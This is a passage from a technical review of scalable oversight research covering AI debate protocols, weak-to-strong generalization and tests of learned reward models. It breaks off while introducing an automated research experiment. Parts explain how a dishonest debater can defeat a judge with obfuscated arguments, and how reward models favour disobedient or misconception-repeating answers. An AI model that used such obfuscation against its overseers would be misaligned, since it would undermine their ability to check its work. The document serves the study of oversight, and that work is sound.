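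Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob points out that an express service takes only two weeks. A complete comparison would involve a huge tree of arguments and counterarguments, but the debate follows just one path through it. If both debaters choose their best arguments, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between two professional Go players is evidence about which is stronger.

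Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a range. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15. There are really six, but she has counted 9 as prime. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob challenges one half:

| Range | Alice's claim | How she divides it | Half that Bob challenges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
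| 0–15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 primes | 2 in 8–11, 1 in 12–15 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 primes | 1 in 8–9, 1 in 10–11 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 prime | 0 at 8, 1 at 9 | 9 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 9 is 3 × 3. If a total is wrong, her number for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob always has something to challenge. If Alice tells the truth, he has nothing to challenge. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of a trillion numbers needs about 40 rounds.

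The same idea works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues treat the judge as a polynomial-time program. On its own, such a judge can solve problems in P, and it can check one system's proofs for problems in NP. With a debate of polynomial length, it can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly.

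The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation and Bob names one he thinks is wrong. For a computation with about a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to find the step Bob named and three more to check it. The researchers prove that, for a problem of size n, reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem an efficient debate can decide.

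These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who gets the last small question right, which people might not do. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may reject a true statement that conflicts with what they already believe, or fail to follow a logical step about unfamiliar concepts. They also point out that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start losing to liars again.

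### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a more fundamental problem they found while testing debates between people. A dishonest debater can often make an argument that contains a fatal error but is so long and complicated that the honest debater can't find the error. They call this an obfuscated argument. They had no solution, and thought the problem might limit amplification as well as debate.

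For another example with prime numbers, suppose Alice claims a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test can show both debaters that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he guesses a range, Alice can divide that range again.

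The PSPACE theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor the number. But this contradicts the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob says there is a flaw somewhere, because Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

One reply comes from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), in which Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. A person could therefore supply a training label for a long legal contract after reading only a few sentences of it.

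The protocol can also handle judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out because she thinks there is a 75% chance that a person would see a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, several raters read the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them see a serious flaw. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K, a measure of how much small changes in individual judgements can affect the final answer, so doubling K means the debate needs about four times as many ratings.

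This approach only works if Alice can write out a complete argument that people could check, given enough time, and if she and Bob can predict human judgements very accurately. An AI system may reach a conclusion in a reasonable number of steps even though the version that people could follow would be far too long to write.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to dividing up the argument but changes Bob's job. He now estimates how likely each of Alice's smaller claims is to be true, rather than having to find the flaw. Alice earns a reward if she picks a claim and correctly says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the reward is larger the further off his estimate is.

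In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that each one has a 10% chance of containing a factor. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 10% is too high, and someone then reveals the truth. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and the other time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She can come out ahead on average only if she knows more than Bob about where the factors are. More generally, with somewhat more computing than Alice uses, Bob can find estimates that she can't tell apart from the truth.

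However, Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a correct argument. The protocol therefore needs arguments whose conclusions don't change much when their parts become slightly less certain. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 claims all being true, and each has a 1% chance of being false. In the worst case, exactly one claim is always false, though which one varies, so the conclusion always fails and ρ is 100. If the conclusion is only that most published studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, then ρ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study produces at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion.

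If an honest Alice has a stable argument and can answer every question it raises, she can win. If she has only a fragile one, she may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because a protocol that let fragile arguments win would let false ones win as well. Their guarantee against dishonest arguments holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The limit on Bob's computing also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each division. That is about a billion for ten parts, so Alice can divide each claim into only a few. (The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.)

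*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims for further debate. Suppose Alice says two-thirds of the papers in a field support her view, but a majority don't. She must have lied about at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support. A random pick from the papers she counted has at least a 25% chance of finding a lie, and 20 independent picks have a 99.7% chance. But if she claims only 50 supporting papers out of 99, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob can object that her argument is too fragile.

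In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. Deep arguments still take many checks. If ρ is 4 and the argument has five levels, the protocol guarantees only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single debate will reach a false claim. That is still much better than searching all 9.5 billion claims when each one splits into 99. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it relies only on people's judgements, with no information about how those judgements fit together.

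Stability may even make the second debater unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful. Their alternative uses one untrusted system, which must prove that it carried out a computation correctly. If the result would stay the same even with 1% of the human judgements behind it wrong, the judge may need to check only on the order of 100 of them.

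All these theorems define the right answer as the one a long process of human judgement would reach. They show how a few judgements can replace a great many, but they can't correct a mistake that people would make throughout the process.

Wrong verdicts can also do more damage in a debate than in ordinary training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know the judge's standards in advance and have to learn them from verdicts. In ordinary learning of this kind, 50 wrong labels need not cause many more than 50 extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, for any fixed number, such as 20, the paper constructs a problem where every wrong verdict can cause that many mistakes, up to a constant factor. It also describes cases where competing debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating ones do after a few mistakes.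 So even if an honest debater could win, training may not produce one.

### When a student can do better than its teacher

Weak-to-strong training leaves the judge's verdicts as they are and trains a stronger student on them, mistakes included. The student may still do better than the judge if it can't easily reproduce those mistakes. For example, if the judge mislabels 20% of cases at random, a student that treats similar cases alike will tend to follow the correct majority.

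Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to explain why a GPT-4 student trained on labels from the much weaker GPT-2 had outperformed its teacher. They proved that, under certain conditions:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

Error is the average squared difference from the truth, and disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.07, the student's error is at most 0.13.

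Suppose that two cases both have a true value of 1, and that the student has to give them the same value. It minimises its squared distance from the labels by choosing their average:

| Teacher's labels | Teacher's error | Student's answer | Disagreement | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 and 0.6 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.6 and 1.0 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1.4 and 1.4 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

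The student completely removes the teacher's errors when they point in opposite directions, but copies a mistake that the teacher makes twice.

The theorem has three main conditions. Error must be measured by squared differences. The set of rules the student can learn must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two rules in the set is also in the set. This is true if training adjusts only the final linear layer of a network. The set must also contain the true rule.

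The proof is geometric. Training moves the student to the point in this set closest to the teacher. If the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth were less than 90 degrees, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving slightly towards the truth, which is possible because the set is convex. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

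Developers can measure the disagreement without knowing any correct answers, but to calculate an improvement from it on tasks that nobody can check, they would also have to know that the student could represent the truth. Suppose the true values are 1 and 3, and the teacher gets both right. A student that must give the same value to both will choose 2. The disagreement is then 1, which is how much worse the student is than the teacher. Charikar and colleagues extend the theorem to students that can only approximate the truth, but this adds a term proportional to the square root of the smallest error the student could achieve. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which could outweigh a gain of 0.07.

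Later work relaxes some of the other conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) proves a similar inequality for classification, using KL divergence to measure disagreement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity as its teacher. If labelled examples are limited, the student may have too little information to reproduce the teacher, including its mistakes.

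In some simple networks, the student can improve greatly on its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, found cases in which the student's error shrinks like the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. They also found conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

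The kind of mistake the teacher makes matters most. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) separates variance, the part of the error that depends on which examples the teacher happened to learn from, from bias, the part that would remain after averaging over teachers trained on different examples. If the teacher's error is mostly variance, there is always a student whose error falls faster than the teacher's as the data grows. Reducing bias requires further conditions.

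People's mistakes about advanced work may well be mostly bias. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, a capable language model can easily learn that preference. It may then match the raters' labels exactly, so its disagreement with them is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. Stopping training early can help if the model learns the truth before it learns the raters' mistakes. But if a mistake is easier to learn than the truth, stopping early could leave the model with the mistake and little of the truth.

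## Tests of evaluators on harder tasks and new subjects

Researchers study what a real evaluator learns from easy cases by training one on cases with reliable labels, then testing it on harder cases or another subject where they know the right answers.

### Good results for the wrong reason

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built a large set of such tests in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They compare the tests to wind tunnels, which let engineers study how an aircraft part might behave in flight without flying it. The set contains 69 distribution shifts in eight categories, and each shift pairs one kind of training example with a different kind of test example. They used the training examples to teach a reward model, built on the language model LLaMA-30B, to pick which of two responses better follows an instruction. They then tested it on new pairs of responses, where guessing would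 score 50%.

Six of the categories involve large changes, such as a new subject, difficulty level or language, and the reward models often did well on these. Training on Python programming gave 84% accuracy on questions about US history. Training on easy Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles found in intelligence tests, gave 75% accuracy on much harder matrices.

The other two categories test for particular mistakes. One prompt, simplified here, asks for an animal that barks and forbids an answer in capitals, but mentions that the responder would receive $100 for using them. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher. They also favoured answers that repeated human misconceptions, and correct answers when the instruction explicitly asked for an incorrect one. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the reward models had learned to recognise a "persona"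 common in internet text, such as a helpful and agreeable person, instead of checking whether a response followed the instruction. Both rules lead to the same judgements on ordinary examples, so the good result on US history doesn't show which one the models learned.

A very simple rule predicted the reward models' choices better than the right answers did. The rule picks the response with lower perplexity, meaning the one that the original language model predicts better. Averaged over the test sets, the reward models were right 66% of the time but agreed with this rule 70% of the time. They were capable of doing better, since training on up to 650 examples of the same kind as the test was enough for nearly perfect scores on most shifts.

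It isn't clear why this happened. The less surprising response was usually the right one in the training examples too, so the reward models might have learned the rule there. But how well the rule worked in training only weakly predicted how closely the reward models' later mistakes matched the rule's (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text may be easier for models to learn, though they call their evidence for this weak. Using larger models helped with the six categories of large changes but, on average, not with the two that test for particular mistakes.

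The researchers also compared seven training methods on 15 of the most difficult shifts. The standard method reached 94% accuracy when the training and test examples were of the same kind, but on unfamiliar examples it achieved only about a twelfth of the possible improvement over the perplexity rule. The method that did best on unfamiliar examples looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad. It achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, but its accuracy was close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts. On familiar examples it was less accurate than the standard method, at 86%. The researchers chose these shifts partly because standard training did badly on them, so the results don't show how often reward models fail in ordinary use.

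### From easy problems to hard ones

Two studies from 2024 gave more encouraging results for difficulty. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) asked whether people need to label hard problems at all. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

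All three scores are on hard questions. The measure works like PGR, except that its baseline is the same model without examples, rather than a weaker model, so it excludes what the model could already do.

On science questions, general-knowledge questions and mathematical word problems, Llama-2-70b usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Ten high-school science and maths questions in the prompt helped it with college questions about as much as ten college questions did. The benefit was smaller when the questions in the prompt were easier. With eighth-grade questions, for pupils aged about 13, the model recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and with third-grade questions it recovered 57%.

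Easy data could even work better if the hard labels were unreliable. When 10% of the high-school labels and 20% of the college labels were wrong, training on the high-school questions gave better results on college questions than training on the college questions did. Hase and colleagues think a few examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining, and don't claim that the examples teach it new skills. This fits the argument that an evaluator could learn to use a pretrained model's own representation of correctness.

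But the models in this study answered questions rather than judging other models' work. The closest thing to an evaluator was a linear probe, a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity to score each possible answer and chose the one with the highest score. Hase and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions during pretraining.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained the reward models on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, in most cases with a label for every step, and then used them to score solutions to problems at levels 4 and 5. They judged a reward model by how much it improved a policy's answers, not by how often it scored solutions correctly.

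The reward models helped choose among solutions. A policy with 34 billion parameters wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem, and the researchers added up the reward model's scores for all solutions that reached the same answer. The answer with the highest total was right 52.5% of the time across all five levels. Policies of the same size, also trained only on easy problems, reached at most 46.0% with a simple majority vote over 256 solutions. These two figures use different numbers of solutions, but using the scores also beat a simple vote in matched comparisons, and by more on the harder problems.

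Similar results appeared in programming. For each interview-level problem, a reward model trained on introductory problems picked the program it rated highest out of 16. Of these picks, 10.7% passed every test, compared with 3.3% of single programs generated without this selection. On the hardest problems the figures were 3% and 0%, but there were only 100 of these problems.

Reinforcement learning gave much smaller gains on hard problems than on easy ones. With one set of training data, a 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems and from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. With another set, it improved from 44.1% to 53.8% on easy problems and from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard ones. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the policy solved about seven more of them with the first set and three more with the second. Most of this combined gain didn't depend on the reward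 model's judgement of solutions to hard problems, since rewarding only correct final answers on easy problems had already raised accuracy on hard ones to 14.1% and 15.3%. A different training algorithm, which used the reward model on all the questions, lowered accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 10.7%.

Sun and colleagues provide good evidence that an evaluator trained on easy tasks can help select answers to harder ones, but much weaker evidence that it can be used to train a policy to do harder tasks.

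### Hard for people or hard for models

Later work suggests that these studies may have made transfer look easier than it is. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of thousands of language models. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, with a model's ability and a question's difficulty in place of two answers' scores. They sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

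Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest tenth of questions did well on other easy ones, but its results fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. Across the datasets, training sometimes made a model worse when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large enough. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

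Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or question length, were only weakly related to what was hard for the models. Kordi and colleagues argue that the "hard" questions in earlier studies probably included many that were easy for models. If so, those studies tested a smaller jump in difficulty than they appeared to.

This doesn't completely overturn the earlier results. Kordi and colleagues started with models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so there may have been little left to gain from a hundred or so easy questions. They also measured improvement over the untrained model, not how much of the benefit of hard data easy data could provide. Difficulty for people also matters for supervision, because it determines which cases people can label. An evaluator has to handle work that is both hard for people and hard for models.

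Hase and colleagues tested models that answer questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models as judges, using 15 language models both to write solutions and to check them. The judges had no special training for the task and didn't see the correct answers. On harder problems they accepted fewer correct solutions, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend.

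The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they rejected good solutions when their own were wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections involved a wrong solution by the judge. Evaluating a solution loses much of its advantage over producing one if the judge has to solve the problem first. On hard mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 65% as the judges' own ability increased, compared with 50% for chance.

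### Current reward models outside their training subjects

Many reward models now write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of this kind on about 74,000 comparisons in mathematics, code and safety. As part of this work they added the subjects one at a time, using ordinary reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model, and measured average accuracy on each:

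| Training subjects | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.7% | 62.9% | 59.9% |
| Mathematics | 83.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics and code | 84.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| All three | 81.8% | 71.8% | 75.2% |

A reward model trained only on mathematics improved about half as much on code as a code specialist did. This isn't too surprising, since both subjects involve checking steps for mistakes. But the same training made the model worse at judging safety, which involves identifying harmful requests and excessive refusals. Adding safety data fixed this but slightly lowered the model's performance on mathematics.

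RM-OPD is designed to avoid such trade-offs. It trains a specialist for each subject, then trains a single model to write critiques to which the specialists assign high probability. This raised average accuracy on the three subjects by 14 points, from 65.5% to 79.5%. On ordinary chat, which was not a training subject, accuracy rose only 1.6 points, from 59.4% before any training to 61.0%. A reward model trained on all three subjects in the usual way scored 58.1% on chat.

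The results for writing were mixed. On test items where the reward model had to prefer the best response to every alternative, RM-OPD scored 52.3% for creative writing and 52.7% for professional content, about five and seven points above ordinary training. Random guessing would score below 50% on these items because one wrong comparison counts as a failure. On simple pairs of creative writing, RM-OPD scored 65.0%, below the 67.7% for ordinary training. Su and colleagues haven't tested whether the method works as well in much larger models.

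Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared several types of reward model in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*. A scalar reward model outputs only a number, while a generative one writes an evaluation that includes its scores. The paper's own design, LatentRM, writes an evaluation and passes it to a scalar model, and is trained to produce reasoning that makes the final scores more accurate. All the models started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and used the same training data.

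| Reward model | Agreement with correct rankings, familiar data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative, untrained | 0.50 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Scalar | 0.67 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative, trained | 0.59 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| LatentRM | 0.71 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

Kendall's tau measures agreement and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The scalar model beat the trained generative model on familiar data but did worse on RM-Bench, a benchmark where wrong answers differ only subtly from right ones. On both new benchmarks, the scalar model was less accurate after training on more than 43,000 examples than the untrained model that wrote out an evaluation.

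Much of the scalar model's error came from the style of the answers. It scored 86.7% on the easy RM-Bench pairs but 61.6% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer is presented more attractively. LatentRM scored 83.5% on the easy pairs and 81.3% on the hard ones. So writing out the reasoning seems to make an evaluator less swayed by presentation, at least if training rewards reasoning that improves the final score.

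These results don't show transfer to new subjects, because the two benchmarks mostly cover mathematics, code, safety and general conversation, which were also in the training data. Lee and colleagues nevertheless call the benchmarks "out-of-distribution". On the part of PPE Correctness that tests whether responses follow precise instructions, the scalar model did best with 64.1%, against 55.4% for LatentRM.

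### What a fixed test can miss

An evaluator's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the work. Zhou and colleagues found that one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

If half of each model's solutions were wrong and the judge accepted all the correct ones, about 24% of the solutions it accepted from the weaker model would be wrong, compared with 45% from the stronger one. A developer who tested the judge on last year's outputs could badly overestimate how well the same judge would do on this year's, even if the problems were no harder.

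Choosing outputs by an evaluator's score amplifies its errors, because it favours the outputs the evaluator overrates. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used for training has to work in the worst case, while their tests measure average accuracy. Sun and colleagues may have seen such overrating in their experiments, where picking the single highest-scoring solution worked less well than combining scores across solutions. They suspected overoptimisation.

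Lee and colleagues also ran a short reinforcement learning test, training a separate policy against each reward model for 100 steps. After adjusting for length, an AI judge preferred the policy trained with LatentRM to the one trained with the scalar model in 58.5% of comparisons, to the untrained policy in 56.9%, and to the one trained with the generative model in 51.5%. By this measure, the scalar model's policy did slightly worse than the untrained policy, though the difference is small enough to be chance. The generative model's lead over the scalar model is larger and less likely to be chance, whereas the scalar model did better on familiar data. Each policy came from a single training run.

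*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) argues that earlier easy-to-hard tests may be too optimistic because their datasets were too tidy. Its own datasets include unbalanced training examples, questions that the model can't answer, and prominent features that have nothing to do with truth. Every prompting and probing method in the study did worse when such a feature was present. Combining several predictors helped with some of these features but didn't remove the problem.

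Researchers could score these tests only because someone already knew the answers. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that people cannot label reliably, however much effort they spend, such as unsolved scientific problems. An evaluator that perfectly imitated a competent person could do well on every test in GENIES, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that methods that work there may fail on superhuman work. They suggest testing evaluators on narrow tasks where models already surpass people but the answers are available, such as predicting the next word of a text.

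## Tests in which a weak model teaches a stronger one

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced weak-to-strong training to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the people and trains a larger one. The experimenters know the right answers, so they can see whether the larger model copies its teacher's mistakes.

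Burns and colleagues hoped that the teacher's labels would only need to draw out what the student had already learned in pretraining, although the training rewarded the student for copying all of those labels, including the wrong ones. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

### Good results on language tasks, poor ones for reward models

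Students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student gets larger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks, such as answering science questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size | PGR falls |
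| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | PGR changes little |

The last task is the most relevant to learned evaluators because the student is a reward model. A PGR of 0.1 means the stronger model gained only a tenth of the advantage over its teacher that correct labels would have given it. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They measured only the reward models' accuracy and didn't train a policy against them, so the experiment doesn't capture any further damage from that training.

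One partial remedy was to train the student on the ChatGPT conversations first, without labels showing which responses people had preferred. This raised PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. Adding early stopping at the best moment brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but identifying that moment required the correct labels.

Another test used a chain of models, each a little larger than the last, in which each model labelled data for the next. This resembles the plan to have every generation of AI systems help supervise its successor. The chain clearly improved the chess results but helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all with reward models.

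### Getting the student to disagree

With unlimited data, a student that fitted its teacher's labels perfectly would become a copy of the teacher, and PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the teacher. The student's true accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training examples.

Their main remedy was a confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own verdicts:

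target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's verdict

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 60% chance of being true and the student gives it 30%. The student's answer is "false", which counts as 0. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.3. This equals the student's own estimate, so training on the example no longer moves the student towards the teacher's estimate.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. The method strengthens the student's confident mistakes in the same way as its correct beliefs, so it relies on the student being right when it disagrees with its teacher.

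EleutherAI, an open-model research group, repeated the language experiments with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average gain could have been due to chance (p = 0.135). Burns and colleagues had also found little effect at these sizes. Several other methods did not help consistently, including training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's improved labels.

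A developer can also ignore some of the teacher's labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that some weak labels harmed the student. They trained a classifier to predict which questions the student could answer by itself, and used the student's own answers for those. This beat competing methods on three benchmarks.

### Reward models that do well only on their own data

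In the experiments so far, the student's test questions resembled the ones it had trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of human or AI preferences and tested them on others. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). A Llama model with 1 billion parameters taught a Llama model with 8 billion, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion taught a Qwen model with 8 billion.

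Here are some of the accuracies, where guessing would score 50%. The last column is for the larger model trained on correct labels from the same training dataset:

| Larger model and training data | Test data | Teacher | Student, ordinary training | Student, anchored | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, Anthropic Harmless | Same dataset | 70.0% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
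| | RAIL | 88.5% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 74.9% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 62.1% | 62.7% | 66.6% | 64.7% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | Same dataset | 74.0% | 75.7% | 77.6% | 79.3% |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.2% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | Same dataset | 75.7% | 72.7% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 59.4% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 58.4% |

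The student that learned from Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by three points on that dataset and slightly exceeded the ceiling, but it was no better than its teacher on RAIL, which is also about harmlessness. A Llama reward model trained in the ordinary way on HelpSteer3 was right on 75.7% of new HelpSteer3 comparisons and 54.4% of Anthropic Helpful comparisons.

These datasets differ in several ways. Prompts in HelpSteer3 are on average more than three times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and preferred responses are about seven times as long. Several people judged each comparison in HelpSteer3, while GPT-4 judged those in UltraFeedback. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from different tastes rather than from mistakes.

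Most of the failure would remain even if the weak teacher never made a mistake. When Le and colleagues trained the larger model on correct labels from one dataset and tested it on another, it scored on average 5.2 points below the same model trained on correct labels from the test dataset. Replacing the correct labels with a weak teacher's labels lowered its score by only another 1.2 points with ordinary training.

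Le and colleagues suspected that training on a single dataset was damaging general knowledge that the student had from pretraining. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student when its internal activity moves too far from the copy's:

loss = disagreement with the teacher + λ × distance from the original model

The distance is the average squared difference in activity at the model's last layer, measured over the words of the responses. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a very weak penalty worked best.

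Anchoring reduced the average number of points lost by using weak labels from 1.2 to 0.2. For the Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, it increased the gain over the teacher on Anthropic Helpful from 0.6 points to 4.4. It also made reward models slightly better at choosing between responses. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without.

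But even with anchoring, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the strength of the penalty or the layer didn't fix this. Training the larger model on correct HelpSteer3 labels also left it below the teacher there, so the two datasets may reward different things. In some other cases, anchoring helped less than ordinary training did. The Llama student that learned from Anthropic Helpful gained 2.1 points on HelpSteer3 with anchoring, compared with 4.6 with ordinary training.

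### A performance gap of one comparison

One student in this study has a PGR of 1,537%, or about 15.4. It is a Qwen model trained with the confidence loss on PKU-SafeRLHF. The teacher scored 87.97%, the student 89.20% and the ceiling 88.05%:

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 ≈ 15.4

The test contains 1,222 comparisons, so the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is about one comparison. The student got about 15 more right than its teacher, a modest improvement, but dividing it by a gap of one makes it look enormous. If the ceiling model had got two fewer comparisons right, the PGR would have been about −15 instead. Scores on this dataset varied by roughly half a percentage point between training runs, which is several times the gap.

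A reward model can also be bad despite a high PGR. In SEAM, the strong model writes arguments and the weak model chooses the label. This method had a PGR of about 42 on the same dataset, but the resulting student was 8.5 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Harmless.

PGR is informative only when the gap between teacher and ceiling is much larger than the noise in all three scores, so Le and colleagues also report the difference between the student's and teacher's scores. Their teachers all scored within about five points of the ceiling, whereas Burns and colleagues often used far weaker ones. The high PGRs that Le and colleagues report therefore don't mean that researchers have solved the problem Burns and colleagues found with reward models.

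### A search guided by the right answers

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student model using a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The main task was to predict which chat responses people prefer, and the test included comparisons from datasets that the student had not trained on. Each agent could run experiments, share findings with the others and submit predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

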